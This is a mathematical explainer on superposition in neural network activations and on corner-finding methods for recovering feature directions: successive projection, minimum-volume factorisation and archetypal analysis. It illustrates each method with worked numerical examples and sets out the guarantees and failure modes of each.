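# Identifying single-source directions in neural network activations under superposition

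## Activations as mixtures of features

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a long list of numbers at each layer before it produces an output. Interpretability research tries to explain these numbers in terms of properties of the input, such as whether the text is in French or the picture contains a dog. A common working assumption is that each property has its own fixed direction in the space of these lists, and that the network adds a multiple of that direction whenever the property is present. Someone who knew the directions could then tell which properties a layer represented. But a layer appears to represent more properties than it has numbers, so the directions must overlap, and almost every observed list is a mixture of several of them.

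Researchers try to recover one direction free of the others by looking for the corners of the cloud of observed vectors, by exploiting the fact that few properties are present at any one time, or by starting from inputs that people have labelled. These methods rest on different assumptions, but nearly all use the same simple model of what a layer contains.

### The additive model

For one input, a layer produces a list of d numbers, the *activation vector* h. The d-dimensional space of such vectors is the layer's *activation space*. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token. The additive model is

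h = Wf + b + noise.

The vector f holds the values of n features. A *feature* is a property of the input whose value the network is assumed to add into the activation. If feature 7 is "mentions a dog", then f_7 is 0 for most texts and positive for those that mention a dog. Column w_i of the d-by-n matrix W is the *feature direction* of feature i, the vector added to the activation in proportion to f_i. The offset b is what remains when every feature is zero, and the noise term is whatever the other terms don't account for. Apart from noise, h = b + f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + ... + f_n w_n. At most k of the n feature values are nonzero on any one input, and k is small.

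Only the step from f to h is linear. Whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its characters, and earlier layers have to compute it.

Most later work uses the model in the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, though they point to related earlier work in neuroscience and the mathematics of sparse signals. Recent versions differ slightly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add the noise term to the product Wf. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, require the feature values to be nonnegative and allow at most k features to be active.

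The term *source* comes from signal processing, where blind source separation means recovering several original signals, the sources, from recordings that mix them. An example is recovering individual voices in a crowded room from a few microphones. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the other names for sources as factors of variation, latent variables, concepts and, in interpretability, features. Interpretability researchers therefore speak of feature directions, or of *monosemantic* units, which respond to only one feature.

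A *single-source direction* is a recovered direction that is parallel to one w_i. A *single-source input* is an input on which only one feature is active, so that h − b, apart from noise, points along that feature's direction. If we had a guaranteed supply of single-source inputs, we could find the features' directions by subtracting b from each h. Ordinary text doesn't guarantee such inputs, because a sentence about a dog is also in some language and some tense.

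This is a hypothesis about trained networks. Without limits on n and k, it is empty, because the equation can fit any data with one direction for each observed vector, one active feature at a time and no noise. The substantive hypothesis is that far fewer directions than observed vectors, with only a few active at once, account for most of what the layer does.

There are reasons to think that activations are mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They also cite the old finding that in word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt and colleagues tested the idea directly on a vision network. They added the activation vectors for a picture of an elephant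 and a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such cases, the sum resembled the combined picture's vector more than the two separate pictures' vectors resembled each other (p < 10^-5). The same comparison on raw pixels showed no significant effect (p ≈ 0.88).

That baseline is lenient. If all three vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, the sum of two would score 0.58 against the third even without additivity. An offset b also complicates the test, because adding two activations counts it twice. The test therefore supports rough additivity in a few cases but doesn't show how large the noise term is. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) cautiously write the model with an "approximately equal" sign and treat it as a claim about a stated set of properties. Some properties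 seem to need more than one direction, and the model as it stands fails for those.

### Superposition, interference and sparsity

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. *Superposition* means storing n > d features in that space, so some of their directions overlap. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) contrasts the thousands of dimensions in each layer of a language model with the millions of concepts the model seems to represent.

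The overlap has a price. Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and one reads feature i by taking the inner product of its direction with the activation, less the offset. The result is

w_i · (h − b) = f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + w_i · noise,

where the sum runs over all the features j other than i. That sum is the *interference*: the part of the readout of one feature that comes from other features with overlapping directions. Levine gives the case of five directions in a plane, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours stand 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31. When two neighbouring features are both active at value 1, the readout of either is 1.31.

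In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. If we allow inner products up to some fixed ε, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. The Welch bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues use throughout, limits how small the largest overlap can be. Among n unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) in absolute value. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.03. A single overlap of that size is harmless, but the combined interference from a thousand active features with such overlaps could swamp the signal.

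Sparsity keeps the error from superposition low because only active features interfere. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest example, which has two features in one dimension, with w1 = 1 and w2 = −1, so that h = f1 − f2. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A decoder estimates feature 1 as the positive part of h and feature 2 as the positive part of −h. It errs only when both features are active, because they cancel and it outputs 0 for both. At p = 0.05 this happens on one input in 400, and the decoder explains about 95% of the variance of each feature. Using the dimension for feature 1 alone, and always outputting 0 for feature 2, gives ten times the total squared error. Superposition loses this advantage at p = 1/2.

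The decoder's one nonlinear step, discarding the negative part, is essential. The best linear readout of the same number h explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A feature can therefore be present even if a linear readout scores poorly.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements through training. They generated artificial features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A small network used a matrix W to compress the features linearly into fewer numbers, then reconstructed them by multiplying by the transpose of W, adding a bias and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimized the squared error, weighted by the importance assigned to each feature.

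With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network represented only as many features as it had dimensions, regardless of sparsity.

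This happens because the training loss falls when the network represents an additional feature and rises with interference. If features are very sparse, most inputs with any active features have only one. On those inputs, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The remaining interference occurs on the rare inputs where several features are active at once.

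Superposition can be observed directly in these toy models because the experimenters chose the features and can inspect W. In a language model, both the features and W are unknown, and the study states that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The independence of the artificial features also matters. Prieto and colleagues trained similar small networks on data recording which of 10,000 common words occur together in Wikipedia passages. Words that tend to occur together received directions that point partly the same way, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Interference between correlated features can therefore be useful to a network, especially when dimensions are scarce or training penalises large weights. The feature directions of a real model are probably not spread as evenly as the corners of a pentagon.

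Superposition is easy to confuse with *polysemanticity*, in which a single neuron, or coordinate of the activation vector, responds to several unrelated things. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature. For example, two neurons might carry one feature each, with directions w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues also report work in which random initialisation put several features on one neuron even though the layer had more neurons than it needed. Finding neurons with mixed responses therefore shows that the neuron axes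 are the wrong directions for isolating features, but it does not show that n exceeds d.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case of superposition that still has some geometry to it uses three features in two dimensions, with unit directions 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−1/2, 0.866), w3 = (−1/2, −0.866).

There is no offset and no noise. Any two of the directions have an inner product of −1/2. By the Welch bound, three unit vectors in a plane cannot all have pairwise inner products smaller than 1/2 in absolute value. The table gives the activation and the three inner-product readouts for a few inputs.

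| f1, f2, f3 | h | w1 · h | w2 · h | w3 · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (−1/2, 0.866) | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, 0.866) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 2 is active, reading along w1 gives −1/2 instead of 0. A ReLU removes this interference. On single-source inputs with positive values, the ReLU readout is exact for all three features. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the readout is nonzero only for those two, but it gives half their actual values.

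When all three features have value 1, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for an input with no active features. No decoder can tell the two inputs apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change h. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by treating the features as amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) then map to the same point in the plane.

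If at most two features are active at once and none is negative, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one set of feature values. Both conditions are necessary. If negative values are allowed, setting features 2 and 3 to −1 produces (1, 0), the same point as setting feature 1 to 1.

### Reading a feature, finding its direction, showing its use

When W is known, as assumed so far, reading a feature's value from h is a compressed sensing problem, which means recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. With a suitable W, a method that searches for the sparsest explanation succeeds once d is of the order of k log(n/k), so the required d grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. A fixed linear readout needs a larger d, growing nearly with the square of k, to be accurate on every sparse input. For features that are either 0 or 1, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove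 that a simple ReLU readout recovers the correct set of active features for almost all random inputs with up to about d/log n active features, provided the overlaps in W are small and evenly balanced. If the guarantee has to cover every possible input, the number of active features drops to the order of √d.

A trained network does not come with W, so W has to be estimated from a collection of activations. This is harder than when W is known, because W and all the values f are unknown together. Accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify W. In the three-direction example, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs every activation in the plane perfectly, with two numbers instead of three, but (0, 1) is not parallel to any of the feature directions. Further assumptions, about sparsity or about which inputs occur, are needed to exclude such alternatives.

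The order and scale of the features cannot be determined under any assumptions about which features are active. Renumbering the columns of W and the entries of f in the same way leaves h unchanged, as does doubling w1 and halving f1. A method that returns (2, 0) has therefore identified w1 as well as possible, which is why a single-source direction need only be parallel to a feature direction. If features can take negative values, the sign cannot be determined either. The offset b is also ambiguous, because adding a constant to f1 on every input and subtracting the same multiple of w1 from b leaves h unchanged. Requiring inactive features to have the value zero removes this ambiguity.

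Whether the network uses a direction is a separate question. Even if the direction is correct and its readout predicts perfectly whether a text mentions a dog, later layers may not use it, or they may use another feature that happens to occur with it. Levine's remedy is to overwrite the activation's component along the direction with its value from a different input, and measure whether the network's behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that in suitable random one-layer networks, without any training, a linear readout can recover whether any two given inputs are both active, even though no later computation in the network depends on those combinations.

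## Finding pure sources at the corners of the data

Feature directions are easier to identify if each feature appears alone on at least one input, even if we don't know in advance which inputs those are. If the feature values are also nonnegative and add up to a fixed total, these single-source inputs lie at the corners of the data cloud, where a short algorithm can find them. The idea was developed in chemistry, satellite imaging and text analysis, where each data point is a measured spectrum or a list of word counts instead of an activation, and the sources are materials or topics.

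### Nonnegative factorisation and its many solutions

If the columns of a matrix X are the data points and the columns of a matrix F are their coefficients, the additive model without offset or noise is X = WF. Given a nonnegative X and a chosen number n of sources, *nonnegative matrix factorisation* (NMF) searches for nonnegative matrices W and F whose product is as close as possible to X. Since nothing is negative, one source can never cancel part of another, so the fitted sources tend to look like parts of the data, such as the topics of a set of documents.

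Pan, Leplat and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time, and that its solutions are often not unique. Non-uniqueness is the bigger obstacle for anyone who wants the true sources. Each row of the table gives an exact nonnegative factorisation of the same two data points, (2, 1.5) and (1, 2.25).

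| Source 1 | Source 2 | Coefficients of (2, 1.5) | Coefficients of (1, 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (0, 3) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| (3, 0.75) | (0, 3) | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| (2, 1.5) | (1, 2.25) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The nonnegative combinations of two sources in the plane fill a wedge with its tip at the origin. Infinitely many wedges contain the data and stay in the positive quadrant, and each one gives a solution. If the true sources are (4, 0) and (0, 3), the two sources in the last row of the table are actually mixtures, but they fit the data just as well.

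### Weighted averages and pure observations

In all three factorisations, the coefficients of each data point add up to one, so the point is a weighted average of the sources. It therefore lies in their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull of two sources is the line segment between them, and the hull of three sources not on one line is a triangle. The hull of n sources in general position is a *simplex* with n corners, and each point in it can be written as a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way.

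A corner, or *vertex*, is a point of the hull that is not a mixture of other points in it. The *separability* assumption is that every source occurs in pure form somewhere in the data. If it holds, the hull of the data is the same as the hull of the sources, its vertices are the pure observations, and every mixture lies between them. Finding the sources is hard in general, but under separability it only requires finding the vertices of a set of points, for which fast algorithms exist.

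This argument requires the coefficients to be nonnegative, but the sources may have negative entries, as activation vectors usually do. If the coefficients sum to one, adding an offset b only shifts the geometry, because Wf + b is the weighted average of the points w_i + b. The corners are then these shifted points, so getting a feature direction from a corner requires knowing b.

The best-known setting is remote sensing. A hyperspectral camera records the light from each pixel in many narrow wavelength bands, usually between 100 and 200 (Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo, 2021, *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). Its spatial resolution is low, so one pixel may cover grass, road and roof, and its spectrum is then roughly an average of the three spectra. Separability, called the pure-pixel assumption in this field, requires one pixel of pure grass, one of pure road and one of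 pure roof.

In text analysis, the data can be a table of how often each word occurs in each document. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (Phelan and Campbell, 2025) treats each word's counts across the documents as a data point. These counts are a nonnegative combination of lists, one per topic, that record how prevalent the topic is in each document. A word that belongs to only one topic, an *anchor word*, has counts proportional to that topic's list. If the documents are the data points instead, separability requires that each topic has a document about it alone. For sound recordings, Pan and colleagues describe a table of the loudness of each frequency at each moment. Here separability requires that each speaker talks alone at some moment.

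Fractions of a pixel add up to one by definition, but word counts don't, since some words are common in every document, and neither do the spectra of pixels in the shade. When all the entries of X are nonnegative, dividing every data point by the sum of its entries fixes this. Each nonnegative combination then becomes a weighted average of the sources, rescaled in the same way. For example, a data point that contains the earlier sources (4, 0) and (0, 3) at full strength is (4, 3). It lies outside the segment between the sources and is longer than either, so it would be mistaken for a corner. After the division, the sources become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data point becomes (0.57, 0.43), which lies between them.

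This division can fail when a data point has negative entries, because the entries can sum to zero, as in (1, −1). We would then need to divide by another linear measure of size that is positive for every source, after removing any offset.

### Successive projection

The *successive projection algorithm* finds the corners one at a time. According to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), Araújo and colleagues introduced it to analyse the components of spectra. The algorithm selects the longest data vector, then projects all the data onto its orthogonal complement, removing each point's component along that vector. It repeats both steps on the projected data until it has selected n points, and returns those points as they were before projection.

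Take the sources (4, 0) and (0, 3), both observed in pure form, with the mixtures (2, 1.5) and (1, 2.25).

| Data point | Length at step 1 | After projection | Length at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| (1, 2.25) | 2.46 | (0, 2.25) | 2.25 |

The first step selects (4, 0). Projecting the data onto its orthogonal complement sets every point's first coordinate to zero, and the second step then selects (0, 3). A further projection would set every point to zero.

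Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that this works for any number of linearly independent sources when there is no noise. A weighted average of different points is always shorter than the longest of them, so the longest data vector must be a pure observation. Because projection is linear, it changes the sources but leaves every data point's coefficients unchanged. The source just found becomes the zero vector, which leaves the same problem with one source fewer. The remaining sources stay linearly independent after the projection, so none vanishes or turns into a mixture of the others. The coefficients can also sum to less than one, because this amounts to mixing in the zero vector, which is never the longest.

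Without the pure observation (0, 3), the algorithm still selects (4, 0) first, but it then selects (1, 2.25), a mixture that is one quarter the first source. The error can't be detected from the fit, which is perfect and has valid coefficients, because the remaining point (2, 1.5) is exactly one third of (4, 0) plus two thirds of (1, 2.25). Gillis and Vavasis show that without separability the algorithm still returns points whose hull has a large volume. These points may be useful but need not be related to the sources. Phelan and Campbell use the algorithm this way to choose words that are frequent and unlike one another, without assuming that true anchor words exist.

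The projections also limit the number of sources the algorithm can find to the rank of W, which is at most d, because each step removes one dimension. The three directions in the plane at 120 degrees to one another form a triangle with three corners, but after two steps every vector is zero, so the algorithm never finds the third corner. *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) discusses a remedy by Arora and colleagues for coefficients that sum to exactly one. It subtracts the first selected point from all the data, which moves that corner to the origin, and projects only from the second step on. This finds one more corner than the rank, which is enough for any simplex. Other variants keep the coefficients nonnegative during the projection and can find all the corners of a hull, whatever its dimension.

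### Noise and the conditioning of the sources

Real data points lie near a simplex, not exactly in it. How much noise the algorithm tolerates depends on how nearly the sources are linearly dependent. The standard measure is the smallest singular value σ of W, the shortest length that Wa can have when the coefficient vector a has length 1. If some source is almost a combination of the others, σ is close to zero. Let K be the length of the longest source, and suppose that the noise on each data point has length at most ε. Gillis and Vavasis prove that if

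ε < σ · min(1/4, 1/(2√(n − 1))) / (1 + 80K²/σ²),

then the selected points match the sources one to one, and each lies within (1 + 80K²/σ²)ε of its source. The ratio K/σ enters as a square and multiplies the noise. At K/σ = 10, the factor in front of ε is about 8,000.

These constants are loose. In the worked example, where K = 4 and σ = 3, the theorem covers noise only up to about 0.005 and allows an error of 143 times the noise. But the algorithm would select the same points even if every point had noise of length 0.3 in any direction, and the error would be at most 0.3. Nadisic and colleagues call the bounds "relatively weak". For years, researchers did not know whether a better proof could remove the square.

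Barbarino and Gillis show that this error bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor when there are three or more sources. They construct a family of sources for which the second selected point has an error proportional to εK²/σ². One example has sources (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The algorithm correctly selects the first source and projects out its direction. This reduces the other two to (0.5, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.1), both of length 0.51. The point halfway between them has length 0.5, so every mixture of the two is nearly as long as the sources. Noise of length 0.003 can make a mixture of 81% of the second source and 19% of the third as long as the second source, and the algorithm may then select the mixture. The error is about 0.1, more than thirty times the noise. Replacing 0.1 by 0.05 in the sources roughly doubles K/σ and makes the ratio of error to noise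 about four times as large.

The same work shows that the error of the first selected point grows only with K/σ, rather than with its square, and that the same is true of both errors when there are two sources. A second run of the algorithm can also improve accuracy. Before this run, the points from the first run provide an estimate of W, which is used to transform the data so that the estimated sources become perpendicular and equally long. Earlier work had shown that this reduces the error to the order of εK/σ, and Barbarino and Gillis prove that this bound is also tight.

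Another attempt to improve the bound fails. In *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection*, Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues (2024) argue that the difficulty of finding corners should not depend on where the simplex lies relative to the origin, and they state a bound that replaces σ with the second-smallest singular value. Barbarino and Gillis give a counterexample to a bound of this kind. Take the sources (0, 1) and (0, 0), with data points (0, 1), (ε, 1) and (0, 0). The algorithm selects (ε, 1) and then (0, 1), and misses the source at the origin by a distance of 1, however small ε is. The position of the origin matters because the algorithm measures length from there. The version that subtracts the first selected point measures length from that point instead, so it selects (ε, 1) and (0, 0), which are within ε of the two sources.

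### Random directions, smoothing and pseudo-points

*Vertex component analysis*, a popular method for hyperspectral images, differs from successive projection only in how it selects a point. At each step it draws a random direction orthogonal to the points already selected, and takes the data point whose inner product with that direction is largest in absolute value. Without noise this also gives a corner, because a linear function on a convex hull is greatest at a vertex. Nadisic and colleagues explain that, with noise, the method has some chance of selecting any point pushed out of the hull. Suppose noise moves the mixture (2, 1.5) in the worked example to (2.1, 1.6), just beyond the segment between the sources. Successive projection does not select it, because its length is only 2.64. Vertex component analysis selects it first for about 3.6% of random directions.

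Both algorithms estimate each source from a single data point, so the estimate contains all of that point's noise. If several pure observations of each source exist, averaging them gives a better estimate. Nadisic and colleagues build on an algorithm by Bhattacharyya and Kannan that takes the p points with the largest inner products at each step and returns their average. Their smoothed versions of vertex component analysis and successive projection did better than the originals on synthetic and hyperspectral data with several pure pixels per material. They also derived the first theoretical guarantee for vertex component analysis under noise, though it does not hold for every run. The user has to choose p, and if it is larger than the number of pure observations, the average includes other sources.

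Pan and colleagues remove that choice by writing every data point as a combination of the others and solving one convex optimisation problem, whose solution also gives the number of sources and the number of pure observations for each. Their method needs a rough estimate of the noise level instead. It also has as many unknowns as there are pairs of data points, so an image with a million pixels requires a lot of computation. The computation for successive projection grows only in proportion to the number of points.

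Jin and colleagues clean the data before looking for corners. They observe that successive projection is biased outward because, among many noisy points near a corner, it selects the one that noise has moved farthest out. In their demonstration with 1,000 noisy points from a triangle, the estimated triangle was much too large. Their algorithm first projects the data onto the best-fitting flat surface of dimension n − 1, which removes most of the noise when d is much larger than n. It then replaces each point with a pseudo-point, the average of all points within a set radius, deletes points with too few neighbours, and runs successive projection on the rest.

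Deleting isolated points also guards against outliers. Every corner-finding method is sensitive to them, because one faulty measurement far from the rest of the data is a corner. Gillis and Vavasis suggest extracting more points than there are sources, fitting all the data with them, and keeping the points that the fit uses most. This keeps sources that contribute to many data points and drops outliers, which contribute only to themselves. But the test can't distinguish an outlier from a source that is present in very few data points.

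### Sources that never appear alone

If no pure observation of a source exists, its corner lies outside the hull of the data, and an algorithm that selects data points cannot return it. *Minimum-volume factorisation* looks for the smallest simplex with n corners that contains all the data. In symbols, it minimises

det(WᵀW) subject to X = WF, with F nonnegative and each column of F summing to one.

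The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the simplex whose corners are the sources and the origin. A simplex that contains the data will still contain it if enlarged, and minimising the volume excludes these looser fits.

Whether the smallest simplex is the true one depends on how widely the data spread within it. The exact requirement is called the *sufficiently scattered condition*. If each data point is represented by its coefficients, three pure sources become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of an equilateral triangle. The hull of the data must contain the largest circle that fits inside this triangle. For more sources, the circle becomes the largest ball inside the simplex. The condition also has a more technical part, which requires that the boundary of the hull touch the ball only where the simplex itself does. If both parts hold, the sources are linearly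 independent and there is no noise, then the minimum-volume solution is unique and consists of the true sources. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) attributes this theorem to two earlier groups.

An example with three sources shows where the condition begins to hold. Suppose every data point contains exactly two of the sources, in proportions a and 1 − a, and all six such mixtures occur. They form a hexagon with two points on each side of the true triangle. At a = 0.8 the hexagon contains the circle, and the true triangle is the smallest one around the data, even though no source makes up more than 80% of any data point. At a = 2/3 the hexagon is regular. Two triangles of equal area then fit around it, one pointing up and one pointing down, and the data don't determine which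 is the true one. At a = 0.6 the upside-down triangle also fits the data perfectly but has only 64% of the area of the true one, so minimising the volume selects the wrong triangle. Its corners have coefficients such as (0.6, 0.6, −0.2), which is two sources added together with a little of the third subtracted.

The sufficiently scattered condition is still a strong requirement, because for each source, at least n − 1 data points must lack it completely. With two sources, the simplex is a line segment and the largest ball inside it is the whole segment, so the condition is the same as separability and the minimum-volume approach has no advantage.

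If the hull only just satisfies the condition, arbitrarily small noise can move the solution to a distant one, as with the regular hexagon. Barbarino and colleagues use a stronger condition with a parameter p, which requires the hull to contain the part of a larger ball that lies inside the simplex. At p = 1 this is separability, and as p rises to √(n − 1) it weakens to the ordinary sufficiently scattered condition. The hexagon with a = 0.8 has p of about 1.23, in a range from 1 to 1.41. They prove that when the factorisation may miss each data point by up to ε, and the noise is small enough, the minimum-volume sources stay close to the true ones, with an error that grows in proportion to √ε. For p very near 1, the error grows in proportion to ε, plus a term for the remaining departure from separability.

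The theorem settles a question that remained open while people were already using the method. Its guarantee is weak for large problems because the noise it permits is inversely proportional to the number of sources raised to the power 4.5. For ten sources, this reduces the permitted noise by a factor of about 30,000. The permitted noise also falls to zero as p approaches its upper limit.

### Archetypal analysis

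Cutler and Breiman introduced *archetypal analysis* in 1994. It describes the data by n archetypes under two constraints: each archetype is a weighted average of data points, and each data point is, as nearly as possible, a weighted average of archetypes. Written out, one chooses matrices B and A to minimise the squared error of

X ≈ (XB)A,

where the entries of A and B are nonnegative and each column sums to one. The columns of XB are the archetypes. Algorithms usually improve A and B in turn and may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. Jin and colleagues mention an application in genetics, where each data point records the gene activity of one cell and the archetypes are characteristic patterns of activity.

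An archetype can average several noisy observations of one source, which successive projection cannot do. But archetypes must lie within the hull of the data, whereas minimum-volume factorisation can place its estimates outside it. On the hexagon of 80:20 mixtures, no archetype can contain more than 80% of any source. Archetypal analysis therefore needs nearly pure observations to recover the sources, even though they aren't part of its definition.

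The method returns archetypes even when the data have no sources in the sense of the additive model. A best set of archetypes exists for any data and any chosen n, because the permitted weights form a closed and bounded set and the error varies continuously with them. For example, points spread evenly over a disc have no such sources, but with n = 3 the best archetypes form a triangle in the disc, and rotating that triangle by any angle gives an equally good fit. Archetypes that change from one sample of the data to the next are therefore a warning that there may be no sources, though stable ones may only reflect the same few extreme observations. A small reconstruction error is also weak evidence of sources, since the error falls to zero once there is an archetype for every vertex of the hull. The constraint does guarantee that every archetype resembles real data, which is why some sparse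 autoencoders use it.

### The assumptions behind corner-finding

For the corners of a cloud of data to be its sources, and for the methods above to find them, the following must hold.

1. All coefficients are nonnegative: f_i ≥ 0 for every source and every data point. The entries of the sources themselves may be negative.
2. The coefficients of each data point sum to one, or a valid normalisation makes them do so. A valid normalisation divides each data point by a linear measure of its size that is positive for every source, after the removal of any offset. Successive projection also accepts sums below one.
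3. The sources are independent. Successive projection and the minimum-volume theorems need linear independence, so there can be at most d sources, a limit that superposition breaks by definition. Subtracting the first point relaxes this to affine independence, under which the sources are the corners of a simplex and there can be at most d + 1 of them.
4. The observations are pure or well scattered. Successive projection, vertex component analysis and archetypal analysis need at least one nearly pure observation of every source, and the smoothed versions need several. Minimum-volume factorisation needs the hull of the data to contain the largest ball inside the simplex, and a larger one if there is noise.
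5. The noise on every single data point is small compared with σ, the smallest singular value of the source matrix, and there are no outliers. Averaging over several pure observations permits more noise on each of them.

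## Why corner-finding fails when features outnumber dimensions

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions cannot be linearly independent, and the standard corner-finding algorithms stop before finding every corner. Other algorithms don't have this limit. The more serious problem is that the corners of the activation cloud may not be features. If several features can be active at once, in amounts that don't add up to a fixed total, the corners are usually combinations of features, and inputs with a single active feature can lie inside the cloud.

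### More corners than steps

Successive projection can take only two steps in the plane. Suppose the cloud is a triangle whose corners are the pure sources (4, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3).

| Source | Length at step 1 | After projection | Length at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | (2, −2) | 2.83 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | (−1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 |

The algorithm selects (3, 3) and then (4, 0). The projections of (4, 0) and (0, 3) lie on one line, so removing the direction of one also removes the other. The algorithm never returns (0, 3), although it is a pure observation and a corner.

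Appending a constant coordinate to every data point raises the limit to d + 1 corners, as does subtracting the first selected point. The vectors (4, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (3, 3, 1) are linearly independent, and successive projection finds all three. A fourth source at (0, 0) exceeds the new limit of three.

With four corners in the plane, a data point can also have more than one set of coefficients. The diagonals of the quadrilateral cross at (1.71, 1.71), which is both 4/7 of (3, 3) plus 3/7 of (0, 0) and 3/7 of (4, 0) plus 4/7 of (0, 3). By Radon's theorem, any set of at least d + 2 points in d dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls intersect, so the same ambiguity arises whenever there are that many corners. Even with a complete list of the corners, one could not determine the feature values of some activations without also knowing which features can occur together.

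The guarantees for these methods also fail. If W has more columns than rows, Wa = 0 for some unit vector a, so σ is zero and the theorem of Gillis and Vavasis allows no noise. The determinant that minimum-volume factorisation minimises is also zero for every such W, so minimising it does not favour any candidate over another.

We can still find all the corners of any hull by using a linear program to test whether each data point is a weighted average of the others. Whether those corners are features depends on the other assumptions.

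### Features on all sides of the origin

If the feature values of each input don't add up to a fixed total, corner-finding needs to normalise by a divisor v · (h − b) for which v · w_i is positive for every feature i. When the feature directions are linearly independent, such a v always exists, and we can choose it so that every v · w_i equals 1. In superposition, such a v may not exist. In the example of three directions at 120 degrees, w1 + w2 + w3 = 0, so for any v the three inner products add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

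Geometrically, all the feature directions must lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. *From bocce to positivity* (2014) notes that this is possible exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the directions.

For random directions, James Wendel found the exact probability in 1962. Tikhomirov (2023), in *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin*, states the conditions: the directions are independent, each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and any d of them are linearly independent. The probability that all n directions lie on one side of some hyperplane is then

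P = 2^(−(n − 1)) · Σ C(n − 1, k), summed from k = 0 to d − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n − 1. As Donoho and Tanner (2008) point out in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, this is also the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At n = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses. At most d − 1 heads is then as likely as at most d − 1 tails, and exactly one of the two must happen, so P is exactly 1/2. Beyond that point it falls quickly. These are the values for 100 dimensions:

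| Features n | Probability that all lie on one side |
|---|---|
| 180 | 93% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 220 | 9% |
| 250 | less than 0.1% |
| 300 | about 3 in a billion |

Tikhomirov shows that the drop happens while n/d is within order 1/√d of 2, and that the formula also holds for vectors with entries of ±1, up to an error exponentially small in d. Hug and Schneider (2021) prove in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* that P approaches 1 or 0 exponentially fast away from n = 2d. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, P is the probability of at most 999 heads in 99,999 fair coin tosses, which is below e^(−24,000).

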